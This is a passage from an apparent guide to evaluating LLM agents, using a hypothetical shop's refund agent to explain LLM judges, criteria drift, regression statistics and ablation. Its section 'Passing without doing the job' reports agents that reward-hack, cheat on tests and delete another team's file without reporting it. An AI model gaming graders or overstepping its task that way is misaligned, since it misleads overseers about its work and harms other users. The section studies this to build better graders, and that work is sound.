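Shankar and colleagues call the first measure coverage. Their "false failure rate" is the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly fails, which is 10% for the strict judge and 2.5% for the lenient one. Their software, EvalGen, picks the grader with the highest coverage among those with a false failure rate of no more than 20%. Under that rule, the shop would choose the strict judge, which seems right for consent, where a missed failure means an unauthorised refund. For tone, the shop might prefer the lenient judge because it wrongly fails fewer good outputs.

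Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion, which makes the imbalance worse. Only two of the 100 sessions had a refund without consent, so a consent judge that passed everything would agree with the person 98% of the time. Two failures are also far too few to test the judge on. The shop could search its logs for more, or make some by deleting the customer's "yes" from good conversations. Adding failures changes the agreement figure but not what the other two measures mean, because each is calculated from only one kind of session. But made-up failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the shop should report results for the two groups separately.

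If the judge does badly, the shop rewrites the judge's prompt and tries again. Husain did this on another project with a spreadsheet. Every few days he sent a colleague 25 to 50 answers with the judge's verdicts and critiques, the colleague added his own, and Husain revised the prompt until the judge and his colleague mostly agreed. The critiques help because they show why a verdict was wrong. One participant in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot, complained that without a justification the model was "kind of a black box". Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, which makes it less likely to invent a reason.

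The shop should set aside some labelled sessions during this work, because a prompt revised to fit 50 particular conversations will look better on those 50 than on new ones. The comparison has to be with people or known facts, not with another model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models grading one another can agree while drifting from human judgment, for example by all scoring fluent answers above accurate ones.

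UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a similar process for a judge that detects cheating in agents' traces. It revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already found by hand to estimate how much it missed. The institute treats the cheating rates it measures with the judge as lower bounds because the judge may still miss some cases. The shop could also use its judge's two shares to correct the failure rate it measures on live sessions.

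### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues found that people's verdicts change, although everything so far assumes they stay the same. They gave nine practitioners the tweet-reading program and EvalGen, in which a language model proposes criteria, the user marks outputs good or bad, and the software chooses graders that match the marks. The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by marking outputs. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

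Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any result that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more results they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. At the end, the nine participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the graders matched their marks, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 6.

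The shop would run into this quickly. Its policy requires an explicit yes. Suppose the agent offers Dana a refund or a replacement lamp, she replies "sounds good", and the agent issues the refund. Nobody at the shop had considered that case when writing the consent criterion. Once they decide that "sounds good" doesn't count as a yes, they have to recheck the sessions they have already marked.

Later research has mostly supported the finding, with some doubt about what causes it. Chopra and colleagues watched 12 people with experience of LLM judges at work and found that they also discovered their criteria gradually. In the ethnographic study, experts made their criteria more descriptive after comparing a chatbot's answers with the judge's scores. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much of this is a real change of standards and how much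 is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Some of its participants narrowed their criteria after seeing outputs. If the shop's reader goes through ten angry conversations in a row, tone may seem more important than it is, which is another reason to pick sessions at random.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this instability by asking 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea. The consistency between the two ratings of that idea was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, so individual ratings moved in both directions more than they rose together.

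Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an LLM judge to fit each person's first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. When they corrected for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed, the apparent improvement disappeared. A research idea is much harder to rate than a refund, so the shop can expect steadier verdicts on whether Dana said yes, but less steady ones on whether the agent explained itself well.

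The study also suggests a precaution. Whenever a new batch comes in, the shop can have its reader mark the same ten old sessions again without seeing the earlier verdicts. If those verdicts have changed, a rise in the share of good sessions may be partly due to a change in how the reader marks. Keeping dated versions of the criteria also helps. Under *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting LLM judges, users record what they mean to measure, how they define each criterion, and how they validated any new ones. The written policy sometimes needs revising too, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes refining it together with the test set.

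### A score that rose from 42% to 95%

Even experienced researchers get tasks and graders wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' own code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini investigated the result, and the team that runs the benchmark then spent three days checking his findings. The final score for the same model was 95%.

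According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, most of the gain came from the agent harness. Running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the benchmark's standard harness raised the score to 78%. The researchers weren't sure why. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the standard harness, so Claude Code wasn't better for every model. *AlphaEval* later found a similar effect on its business tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex.

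The other 17 points came from errors in nine tasks. The benchmark's team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range shrank to a single point, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Anthropic mentions an answer of "96.12" that failed because the grader expected "96.124991…". Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. The team regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and removed the ninth because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

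These errors had been there from the start, but the best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, so few got far enough for the errors to matter. Stronger agents solved some tasks by valid methods that the team had not expected, and the graders marked those solutions wrong. The refund agent's suite could go wrong in the same way after a change of model. If a new model correctly splits a $64 refund between a gift card and a Mastercard, but the expected database allows only one payment, the model's score will fall.

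Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the traces. These should include passes as well as failures, because an agent can pass when it should have failed, and correcting wrongly failed trials can only raise the score.

### Passing without doing the job

Some wrong passes come from careless graders. Others come from agents that find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. The published rates differ enormously:

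| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only the free space would have passed the agent. The expected database in Dana's task catches this kind of damage because every other record must stay unchanged.

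These rates are for Gray Swan's scenarios, and a refund agent on the same model might cheat much more or less. But cheating can make a pass rate misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked the traces of 22 models on a set of cybersecurity exercises, looking for cheating such as looking up published answers. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A team choosing between models on pass rates alone could easily have picked one that scored higher because it cheated more.

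Telling the agent not to cheat helps, but not enough. In Kouremetis's study, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the sternest instructions, but for four models the instructions sometimes made cheating worse. Agents also seem to cheat more when they can see the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) experimented with six leading models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated. The refund agent should therefore know the returns policy but have no access to the graders or the expected database.

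The shop also has to avoid graders that rely on the agent's own claims. Suppose `issue_refund` has a `customer_confirmed` field, and the consent grader checks that it is set to "true". The agent can set it to "true" without asking Dana. A better grader would check Dana's messages for her agreement.

### How three companies built theirs

Rechat's suite, which Husain described in March 2024, is the best-documented early example. Changes to the prompt improved Lucy quickly at first, but then progress stopped. Fixing one failure caused another, the prompt grew long and unwieldy as Rechat added instructions for special cases, and the team had little beyond general impressions to judge how well Lucy was doing.

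Rechat responded to this by writing hundreds of automated tests. Some covered a single feature, such as the property search. Others applied to all features, including one that searched every reply for the long internal ID numbers that Lucy was supposed to keep from users. The team added tests as it found new failures. It also built its own screen for reading traces, which showed the conversation next to the customer records. Husain says such a tool takes less than a day to build. The team moved on to human and model graders, and later to fine-tuning, only after the coded tests were in place.

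Husain worked on the project as a consultant and sells this kind of help. His evidence of improvement is a chart showing that one error became less common after a fix, and he doesn't give overall success rates from before and after. The case is convincing evidence of how a team can build a suite around a hosted model, but weaker evidence of how much the suite was worth.

Anthropic describes two more recent cases. Descript makes video-editing software with an agent that edits on request. Its team settled on three criteria: the agent should not break anything, should do what the user asked, and should do it well. People graded the results at first. The team then switched to LLM judges, using criteria written by the product team, and people still check the judges periodically. Descript runs one suite to measure quality and a separate one to catch regressions.

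Bolt's agent builds web apps, and it already had many users when the company started on its evals. Over three months, the team built a system that runs the agent and grades the apps it produces. Code analysis checks for faults without running the app, a second agent tries the app in a browser, and LLM judges assess things like whether the agent followed instructions. The browser agent is an outcome grader, like the refund agent's database check, but the outcome it checks is an interactive app.

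Anthropic does not report what either company gained, and it thanks Bolt as one of the customers and partners it learned from. Bolt's three months give some idea of how much work it takes to build a full evaluation system late. Anthropic argues that waiting makes the job harder, because a team that starts early can turn its product requirements directly into tasks, while a team that starts late has to work out the intended success criteria from a running system.

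## How can a team tell a regression from chance?

Suppose the shop's suite has grown from 30 tasks to 100. Last week the refund agent passed 90 of them. Since then someone has told it to keep replies short, and today it passes 83. The new instruction may have made the agent worse, or the drop may just be chance.

### Running the suite on every change

Once the agent almost always passes a hard task in the capability suite, the task can "graduate" to the regression suite, as Anthropic puts it. A few passes in a row are weak evidence that a task is ready to move. An agent with a 60% chance of success will pass five trials in a row about 8% of the time, so among many hard tasks, a few will look solved by luck. Thirty passes in a row would be much better evidence, because even an agent with a 90% success rate does this only about 4% of the time.

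Software teams use continuous integration, a service that runs their tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes the same for AI assistants, with one in a clinical research platform as its example. A fixed regression suite of core workflows and past failures runs whenever the team changes the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after any major update to the documents themselves. The results help determine whether the new version may go live. The shop would also need to run its suite on a schedule, since a change by the provider would not trigger a run.

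Some tests can avoid the model's randomness. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run, then replays some parts from the record while new code handles the rest. The shop could replay the conversation in which its agent tried to refund the wrong card and check that the new version of `issue_refund` rejects the call. For all six failures that Chawla and Koul recorded, their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, though they simulated the model in these runs. Such a test uses few resources and is repeatable, but a recorded reply can't show how the model would respond to a new prompt.

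A team has to run its agent live to check for regressions, and the usual rule of blocking a release whenever a test fails then stops working. If the regression suite has 100 tasks and the agent passes each of them 98% of the time, all 100 will pass in only 13% of runs. The other 87% of runs would block a release even if nobody had changed anything.

### Why an agent passes and fails the same task

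A model normally chooses its tokens partly at random, so one different word early in a conversation can lead to a different tool call, whose result influences every later step. The simulated customer's replies vary too. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes and fails without any change to the software, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this variation in agents to flaky tests.

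Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They ran each combination of three models, two agent harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

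Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, because of numerical fluctuations that also affect hosted models. Lowering the temperature can also change what the suite measures. In one harness, one model averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. An agent that passes a task 60% of the time in production might pass it every time at zero, so the shop would miss the failures that its customers see in the other 40% of runs.

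### One success or several in a row

Two measures describe how an agent does over repeated trials. **pass@*k*** is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and **pass^*k*** is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With a 75% success rate, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for a coding tool that can write three patches and keep one that works. The refund agent gets one chance with each customer, so if three people write in with Dana's problem, it has about a 42% chance of serving all three correctly.

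The shop doesn't know *p*, so it has to estimate both measures from its trials. If *c* of *m* trials succeeded, the estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the trials. With 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%.

The shop should calculate this for each task and then average over the tasks, because the average success rate alone can be misleading. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model Devstral 2 succeeded in 63.5% of trials in one harness. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have solved only about 10% of them five times in a row. It solved 49.1% all five times, because it could do many tasks almost every time and others almost never. An agent like that is easier to manage than one that is unreliable at everything, since the shop can give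 the tasks it almost always fails to an employee.

### Comparing 83 with 90

The simplest calculation treats the two runs as separate samples. The standard error of a pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.0 points for 90 passes out of 100 and 3.8 points for 83. Combining these gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference. The seven-point fall is about 1.5 times that (*z* ≈ 1.5). If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time, so the fall is not significant by the usual standard of a *p*-value below 5%.

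But the runs used the same 100 tasks, and this calculation ignores which ones failed. Suppose the results were these:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **Old version fails** | 1 | 9 |

Only nine tasks changed. If the new instruction made no difference, each was as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of one or no heads in nine tosses is (1 + 9)/512, or about 2%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives *p* ≈ 0.04, so the same fall is now significant.

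This is McNemar's exact test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates it with the same eight and one, but in a set of only 20 cases. The difference there is 35 points instead of seven, yet the *p*-value is the same because cases on which both versions agree don't enter the calculation. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact test because a common approximation to it needs about 25 changed results.

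The test result depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, as well as on the net change in score. If 12 tasks had gone from pass to fail and five the other way, the score would also have fallen from 90 to 83, but *p* would be 0.14. If fewer than six tasks change, the test can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if all of them get worse.

Miller recommends paired comparisons because they remove much of the noise without adding tasks, provided that the two versions mostly have trouble with the same tasks. The shop therefore has to save the result of every task, not just the total. It should also run the old version again alongside the new one, since the provider's servers may have changed since last week's run.

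### How many trials a team needs

A non-significant result may only mean that the suite was too small. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. For two separate samples, the number of trials per version that gives 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Real change in success rate | Independent trials per version |
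|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | about 30 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,800 |

With its 100 tasks, the shop would therefore miss a three-point fall, about the size of a drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code in 2026.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. Miller's version of the formula replaces the term in square brackets with ω² + σ²<sub>A</sub>/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ²<sub>B</sub>/*K*<sub>B</sub>, where ω² measures how much the true difference between versions A and B varies from task to task, each σ² is the random variation between trials of the same task, and each *K* is the number of trials per task. If ω² is 1/9 and there is no variation between trials, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 tasks.

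By the same formula, repeated trials make smaller differences detectable. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help much less, because they shrink only the σ² terms, not ω². The shop therefore needs more tasks to learn whether its agent has become worse at refunds in general, but enough trials of the same tasks will show whether the agent still does these 100 jobs as well as before.

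Either way, the shop should average the trials of each task, then compare the averages. Five trials of Dana's task are not independent evidence about refunds, so treating 500 trials of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would make the error bars too narrow.

Running enough trials can get expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in a single scenario takes about 100 trials. For 50 scenarios, that means 5,000 trials per check, or $25,000 to $75,000 if each trial costs $5 to $15. Those prices are for complex agents, but Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, about three cents each, and a refund chat would probably cost closer to that. A team also needs 100 trials per scenario only if it wants to detect a ten-point drop in each scenario separately.

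Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the shop wants to know if the success rate on a kind of refund is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. Each failure is twice as likely under the lower rate (20% against 10%), so it doubles the odds of a fall, and each pass multiplies them by 8/9. The shop multiplies these factors together as results come in and stops when the product reaches 18, which indicates a fall, or about 0.105, which indicates none. Five straight failures or 20 straight passes at the start would be enough to stop. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% and the chance of missing the fall near 10%. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%.

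Bhardwaj also compares summaries of the traces, such as which tools the agent used, and reports that this detected 86% of changes, while pass/fail results detected none. But a trace can change without the agent getting worse, so a detected change is a reason to look more closely rather than to block a release.

### Error bars on small suites

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised suites are too small for the theorem to apply. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the error bars contained the true success rate. At 100 questions, error bars that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests.

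At 100 tasks that is a modest error. The error is greater when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, and a regression suite's pass rate is always near 100%. If the agent passes all 30 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the shop could be certain that the agent never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 passes out of 30, and from 83% to 94% for 90 out of 100. For paired comparisons on small suites, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing.

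### Tasks that resemble one another

A suite can also have fewer independent tasks than its total suggests. Suppose the shop made its 100 tasks by writing ten variants of each of ten situations, changing only the names, goods and dates. If the agent misreads the 30-day rule, it may fail all ten deadline tasks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on school maths questions made from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Survey statisticians estimate how many times larger grouping makes the variance with the formula 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results within a group are. If ρ were 0.5 for the shop, the variance would be 5.5 times as large, and its 100 tasks would be equivalent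 to about 18 independent ones. Qiu found that the formula underestimated the increase on the maths questions by 13% to 21%.

Some groupings matter less. The coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but ρ within a project was only about 0.04, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Miller found a much larger effect on a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, where accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

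The shop's *p*-value of 0.04 assumes that the nine changed tasks are independent. If all eight new failures involve the same misread deadline, they are closer to one piece of evidence than eight. That weakens the case for a general decline, but the shop may have found a specific fault.

### Many checks and very rare failures

The shop could test five groups of tasks with four graders each, which makes 20 checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Similarly, a team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best score tends to overestimate how good that prompt is, because the more prompts it tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance.

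One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each check, such as a *p*-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* reports 23 comparisons, four of them significant at the 5% level. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, one of the four was borderline and the other three were not significant.

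More simply, the shop can repeat any check that raises an alarm, using only fresh trials. The chance that any of the 20 checks raises a false alarm twice is about 5%. The shop must decide on the number of trials beforehand, because a team that keeps rerunning a failed check until it passes will eventually approve almost anything.

Tasks the agent must never fail need a different calculation. Suppose the agent has never sent Dana's money to the stranger who knows her name and postcode. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* when *n* is large, at 95% confidence. So 300 clean trials only show that the rate is probably below 1%, and five clean trials are compatible with a rate of 45%. Even the 300 trials cover only this stranger and this trick. For a danger like this, a check in the code that prevents the refund protects better than any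 number of trials.

### Testing slice by slice

A total can hide a regression if the agent improves elsewhere. These invented results for the shop are an example:

| Slice | Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine returns | 40 | 35 | 39 |
| Explaining a refusal | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Deadlines | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Handovers | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Identity and consent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
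| **Total** | **100** | **87** | **90** |

The total has gone up by three, but the agent now fails almost half of the 15 deadline tasks. If six of those went from pass to fail and none went from fail to pass, *p* is 0.03. That isn't conclusive with five slices to check, so the shop should rerun the deadline tasks several times on both versions.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two model changes and two prompt changes to a coding agent, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The software defined slices by the old version's behavior rather than by subject. Each slice contained tasks on which that version had behaved similarly and had either mostly passed or mostly failed. The software counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all.

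| Change | Score before | Score after | Regressed slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls instead of commands in text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the agent improved overall but scored worse on some slices, and it is uncertain how many of those slices really got worse. Many had only five or six tasks, so one extra failure was enough to count as a regression. The software had also chosen slices in which the old version's results were nearly uniform. A slice with a perfect score can only stay the same or fall, so even a second run of the unchanged agent would probably have produced some "regressed" slices.

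The third change also shows how noisy total scores are. It lowered the score by almost six points on 500 tasks, but treating the two runs as separate samples gives a *z* of only about 1.8, which is not statistically significant.

CASPER is also meant to save money. It runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, then predicts which slices have regressed so that developers can examine those first. Muse and colleagues scored its rankings by how early the regressed slices appeared, and it beat a random order by 8% to 49%. Random order is an easy baseline to beat, and they tested CASPER only on coding tasks, where the agent's logs contain clues such as which files it edited. A team with 100 refund tasks can run them all and define its slices by hand, using the headings of its returns policy.

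### When to block a release, rerun or read traces

Zhou advises deciding in advance which results will block a release and which will lead to further review, because otherwise even good tests may have no influence. Suppose the shop runs every task five times on each version. It could use these rules:

| Result on the new version | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A task that the agent must never fail fails in any trial | Block the release and read the trace |
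| A regression task fails at least three of its five trials | Block the release and read the traces |
| A regression task fails two of its five trials | Run it 20 more times on both versions |
| A slice or the whole suite falls, with *p* below 0.05 | Rerun it on both versions with fresh trials, and block the release if the fall recurs |
| The score falls, but *p* is above 0.05 | Run more trials unless the largest plausible loss is tolerable |
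| The score rises sharply | Read some of the new passes before releasing |

The limits for regression tasks are set for an agent that normally passes each one about 98% of the time. In a suite of 100 such tasks, about ten will fail at least one of their five trials by chance, so one failed trial on a task needs no action. There is roughly a one in three chance that some task will fail two or more trials, but less than a 1% chance that any will fail three. If the normal success rate were only 90%, some task would fail three trials in more than 40% of runs, so unreliable tasks belong in the capability suite.

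The rule for a fall with *p* above 0.05 stops the shop from treating "not significant" as "safe". Bhardwaj's software avoids the same mistake by returning "inconclusive" as a third verdict, alongside "pass" and "fail". In the unpaired comparison of 90 with 83, the plausible range runs from a gain of two points to a loss of 16. If the shop can't accept a 16-point loss, it doesn't yet have enough evidence to release.

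The 5% limit is a convention, and the shop can adjust it according to how much harm a wrong decision would do. Removing the instruction to keep replies short would do almost no harm even if the drop were due to chance, so the shop could reasonably remove it on weaker evidence than *p* = 0.04. It should still read the eight conversations that went from pass to fail. If the agent left out the explanation about Dana's Visa in most of them, the shop will know what to fix without running another trial.

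## How does a suite guide changes to prompts and workflow?

When the pass rate falls, the shop knows something is wrong and can often find a likely cause by reading the failed conversations. It can only guess whether a fix will work until it makes that one change and runs the suite again.

### One improvement cycle

The refund agent's costliest failure was refusing valid returns because it counted the 30 days from the order date. Suppose the shop adds "from delivery" to the prompt, but the agent still gets many deadlines wrong. The next cycle might go like this, with invented figures:

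1. The shop collects 40 deadline tasks. It works with 20 of them and keeps the other 20 aside as held-out tasks. In five trials of each working task, the agent passes 62 out of 100.
2. Someone reads the 38 failures. In most of them the agent states the right rule but the wrong number of days. `get_order` returns four dates (ordered, paid, dispatched and delivered), and the agent seems to pick the wrong one or miscount.
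3. A programmer makes `get_order` also return the number of days since delivery. Nobody touches the prompt. The shop writes down its prediction that deadline tasks will improve and other tasks will stay the same.
4. The new version passes 95 of 100 trials on the working tasks.
5. The shop runs both versions on the held-out tasks, which nobody consulted while designing the fix.
6. It compares the two versions on the rest of the suite, and on cost and speed.

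| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Working deadline tasks | 62 of 100 trials | 95 of 100 trials |
| Held-out deadline tasks | 60 of 100 trials | 92 of 100 trials |
| All other tasks | 381 of 425 trials | 384 of 425 trials |
| Average cost of a chat | 3.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Typical length of a chat | 41 seconds | 38 seconds |

The fix improved results on the held-out tasks almost as much as on the working ones, so it is not specific to the 20 tasks that prompted it. The three extra passes on other tasks could easily be due to chance. The chats are slightly cheaper because the agent no longer uses tokens to work through the calendar.

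The held-out check works only if the two groups are separate. If the shop wrote several variants of one situation, changing only the names, all the variants should go in the same group. No one should read the held-out traces for ideas about the next fix, because that would turn the held-out tasks into working tasks.

When better quality costs more, the shop can compare the two in dollars. It estimated that a wrongly refused return costs $25, and this happened in 4 of 100 sessions, for an average loss of $1 per chat. A stronger model that prevented most of those refusals would be worth using even if it doubled the three-cent cost of a chat. Changing the tool is still better because it adds no running cost.

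### Finding the faulty part

In this example the traces pointed to the cause. When they don't, the shop can remove one component at a time and measure the effect, which is called ablation. Anthropic found a harmful instruction in Claude Code's prompt this way in 2026. The shop can also replace a component with a version that it knows to be correct. Here are some results it might have got on the 20 working tasks before the repair, again invented:

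| What the shop changes for the test | Trials passed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 of 100 | |
| Deletes "keep replies short" from the prompt | 64 of 100 | This instruction is not to blame |
| Pastes in the correct policy page instead of letting the agent search for it | 63 of 100 | Retrieval is not to blame |
| Supplies the correct number of days | 95 of 100 | The agent applies the rule well once it has the number |
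| Uses a stronger model | 90 of 100 | A stronger model can work out the number itself |

Two of the changes help, so looking for a single cause would be misleading. The current model is poor at a calculation that either a tool or a better model could do. The table lists the fixes that work, and the shop can choose the cheapest.

Ablation can mislead when two components do the same job. If both the prompt and the retrieved policy page contain the 30-day rule, deleting either copy may change nothing, and the shop could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need the rule.

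Some faults are easier to find by testing a component on its own. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents in three layers. The lowest layer tests single components, such as whether a weather tool returns plausible values for Munich. The middle layer tests how components work together, often replacing the model with a mock that returns replies the developer has scripted. The top layer tests the whole agent. If a layer fails, the slower and more expensive layers above it don't run.

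One of their tests resembles the refund agent's work. A customer gives a name and a new phone number and asks a driver-assistance agent to update the account. The test searches the trace for a call that looks up the customer and another that updates the record with the new number. It doesn't check the wording of the reply, so the developers can translate the customer's message into German or Chinese and keep the same check. In another test, a mock supplies the agent's first replies, and the real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres. This lets the developers test a late stage of a conversation without relying on the model to reach it.

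A mock, like a recorded reply, can only test the code around the model. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and more reusable tests, but they base this on their developers' impressions. They say measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing teams with and without such tests.

### Why teams collect results they cannot use

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 and found that 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap".

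Some results were too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot called it patronising. The team believed her, but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Precise scores could be just as hard to act on. One interviewee asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" (Groundedness is how well the source documents support an answer.) The developers had no plan beyond watching the trend, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another interviewee explained that a failure could come from a combination of six components, so the team had to develop separate tests to find the cause.

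The researchers propose three remedies, drawn from what the more successful teams did:

- Plan the response before building. For each component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would notice it, and what the team could adjust.
- Keep a shared record of observations, and meet weekly for half an hour to update the criteria. Ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong as well as marking it wrong.
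- Change one thing at a time, and log the change, the date, the effect and whether the team kept it.

One team said that keeping such records had saved it weeks. There is little other evidence that the remedies work, since the researchers interviewed people and did not test them. Changing one thing at a time can also miss improvements that need two changes together. For example, a new tool may do nothing until the prompt mentions it, in which case the shop should test both as one change.

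The refund agent's cycle avoids much of the gap because its tasks are narrow. "Passes 62% of deadline tasks" suggests where to look, unlike "quality: 4.6 out of ten". But somebody had to notice the deadline problem before writing those tasks, and van der Maden and colleagues defend informal "vibe checks" for this earlier step. Twelve interviewees started by trying the system out. The researchers think this is a necessary response to systems whose quality depends on context and on who is judging, whereas earlier research treated it as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

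Two developers used intuition to choose their criteria, then applied them more systematically. One, who was building an educational product, analyzed his own reactions to its output and turned them into written criteria. The other, who made a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud, and scored each one in a spreadsheet. Informal checks can reveal a problem that no task in the suite covers, but they are a poor way to find out whether a new prompt has lowered the agent's score by three points, because nobody can notice a difference that small in a few chats.

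### The same model in four products

The size of the possible gain without training is easiest to see when different harnesses use the same model. In about March 2026, *AlphaEval* tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time and since superseded, in four commercial agent products. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex was much wider in some kinds of work than in others:

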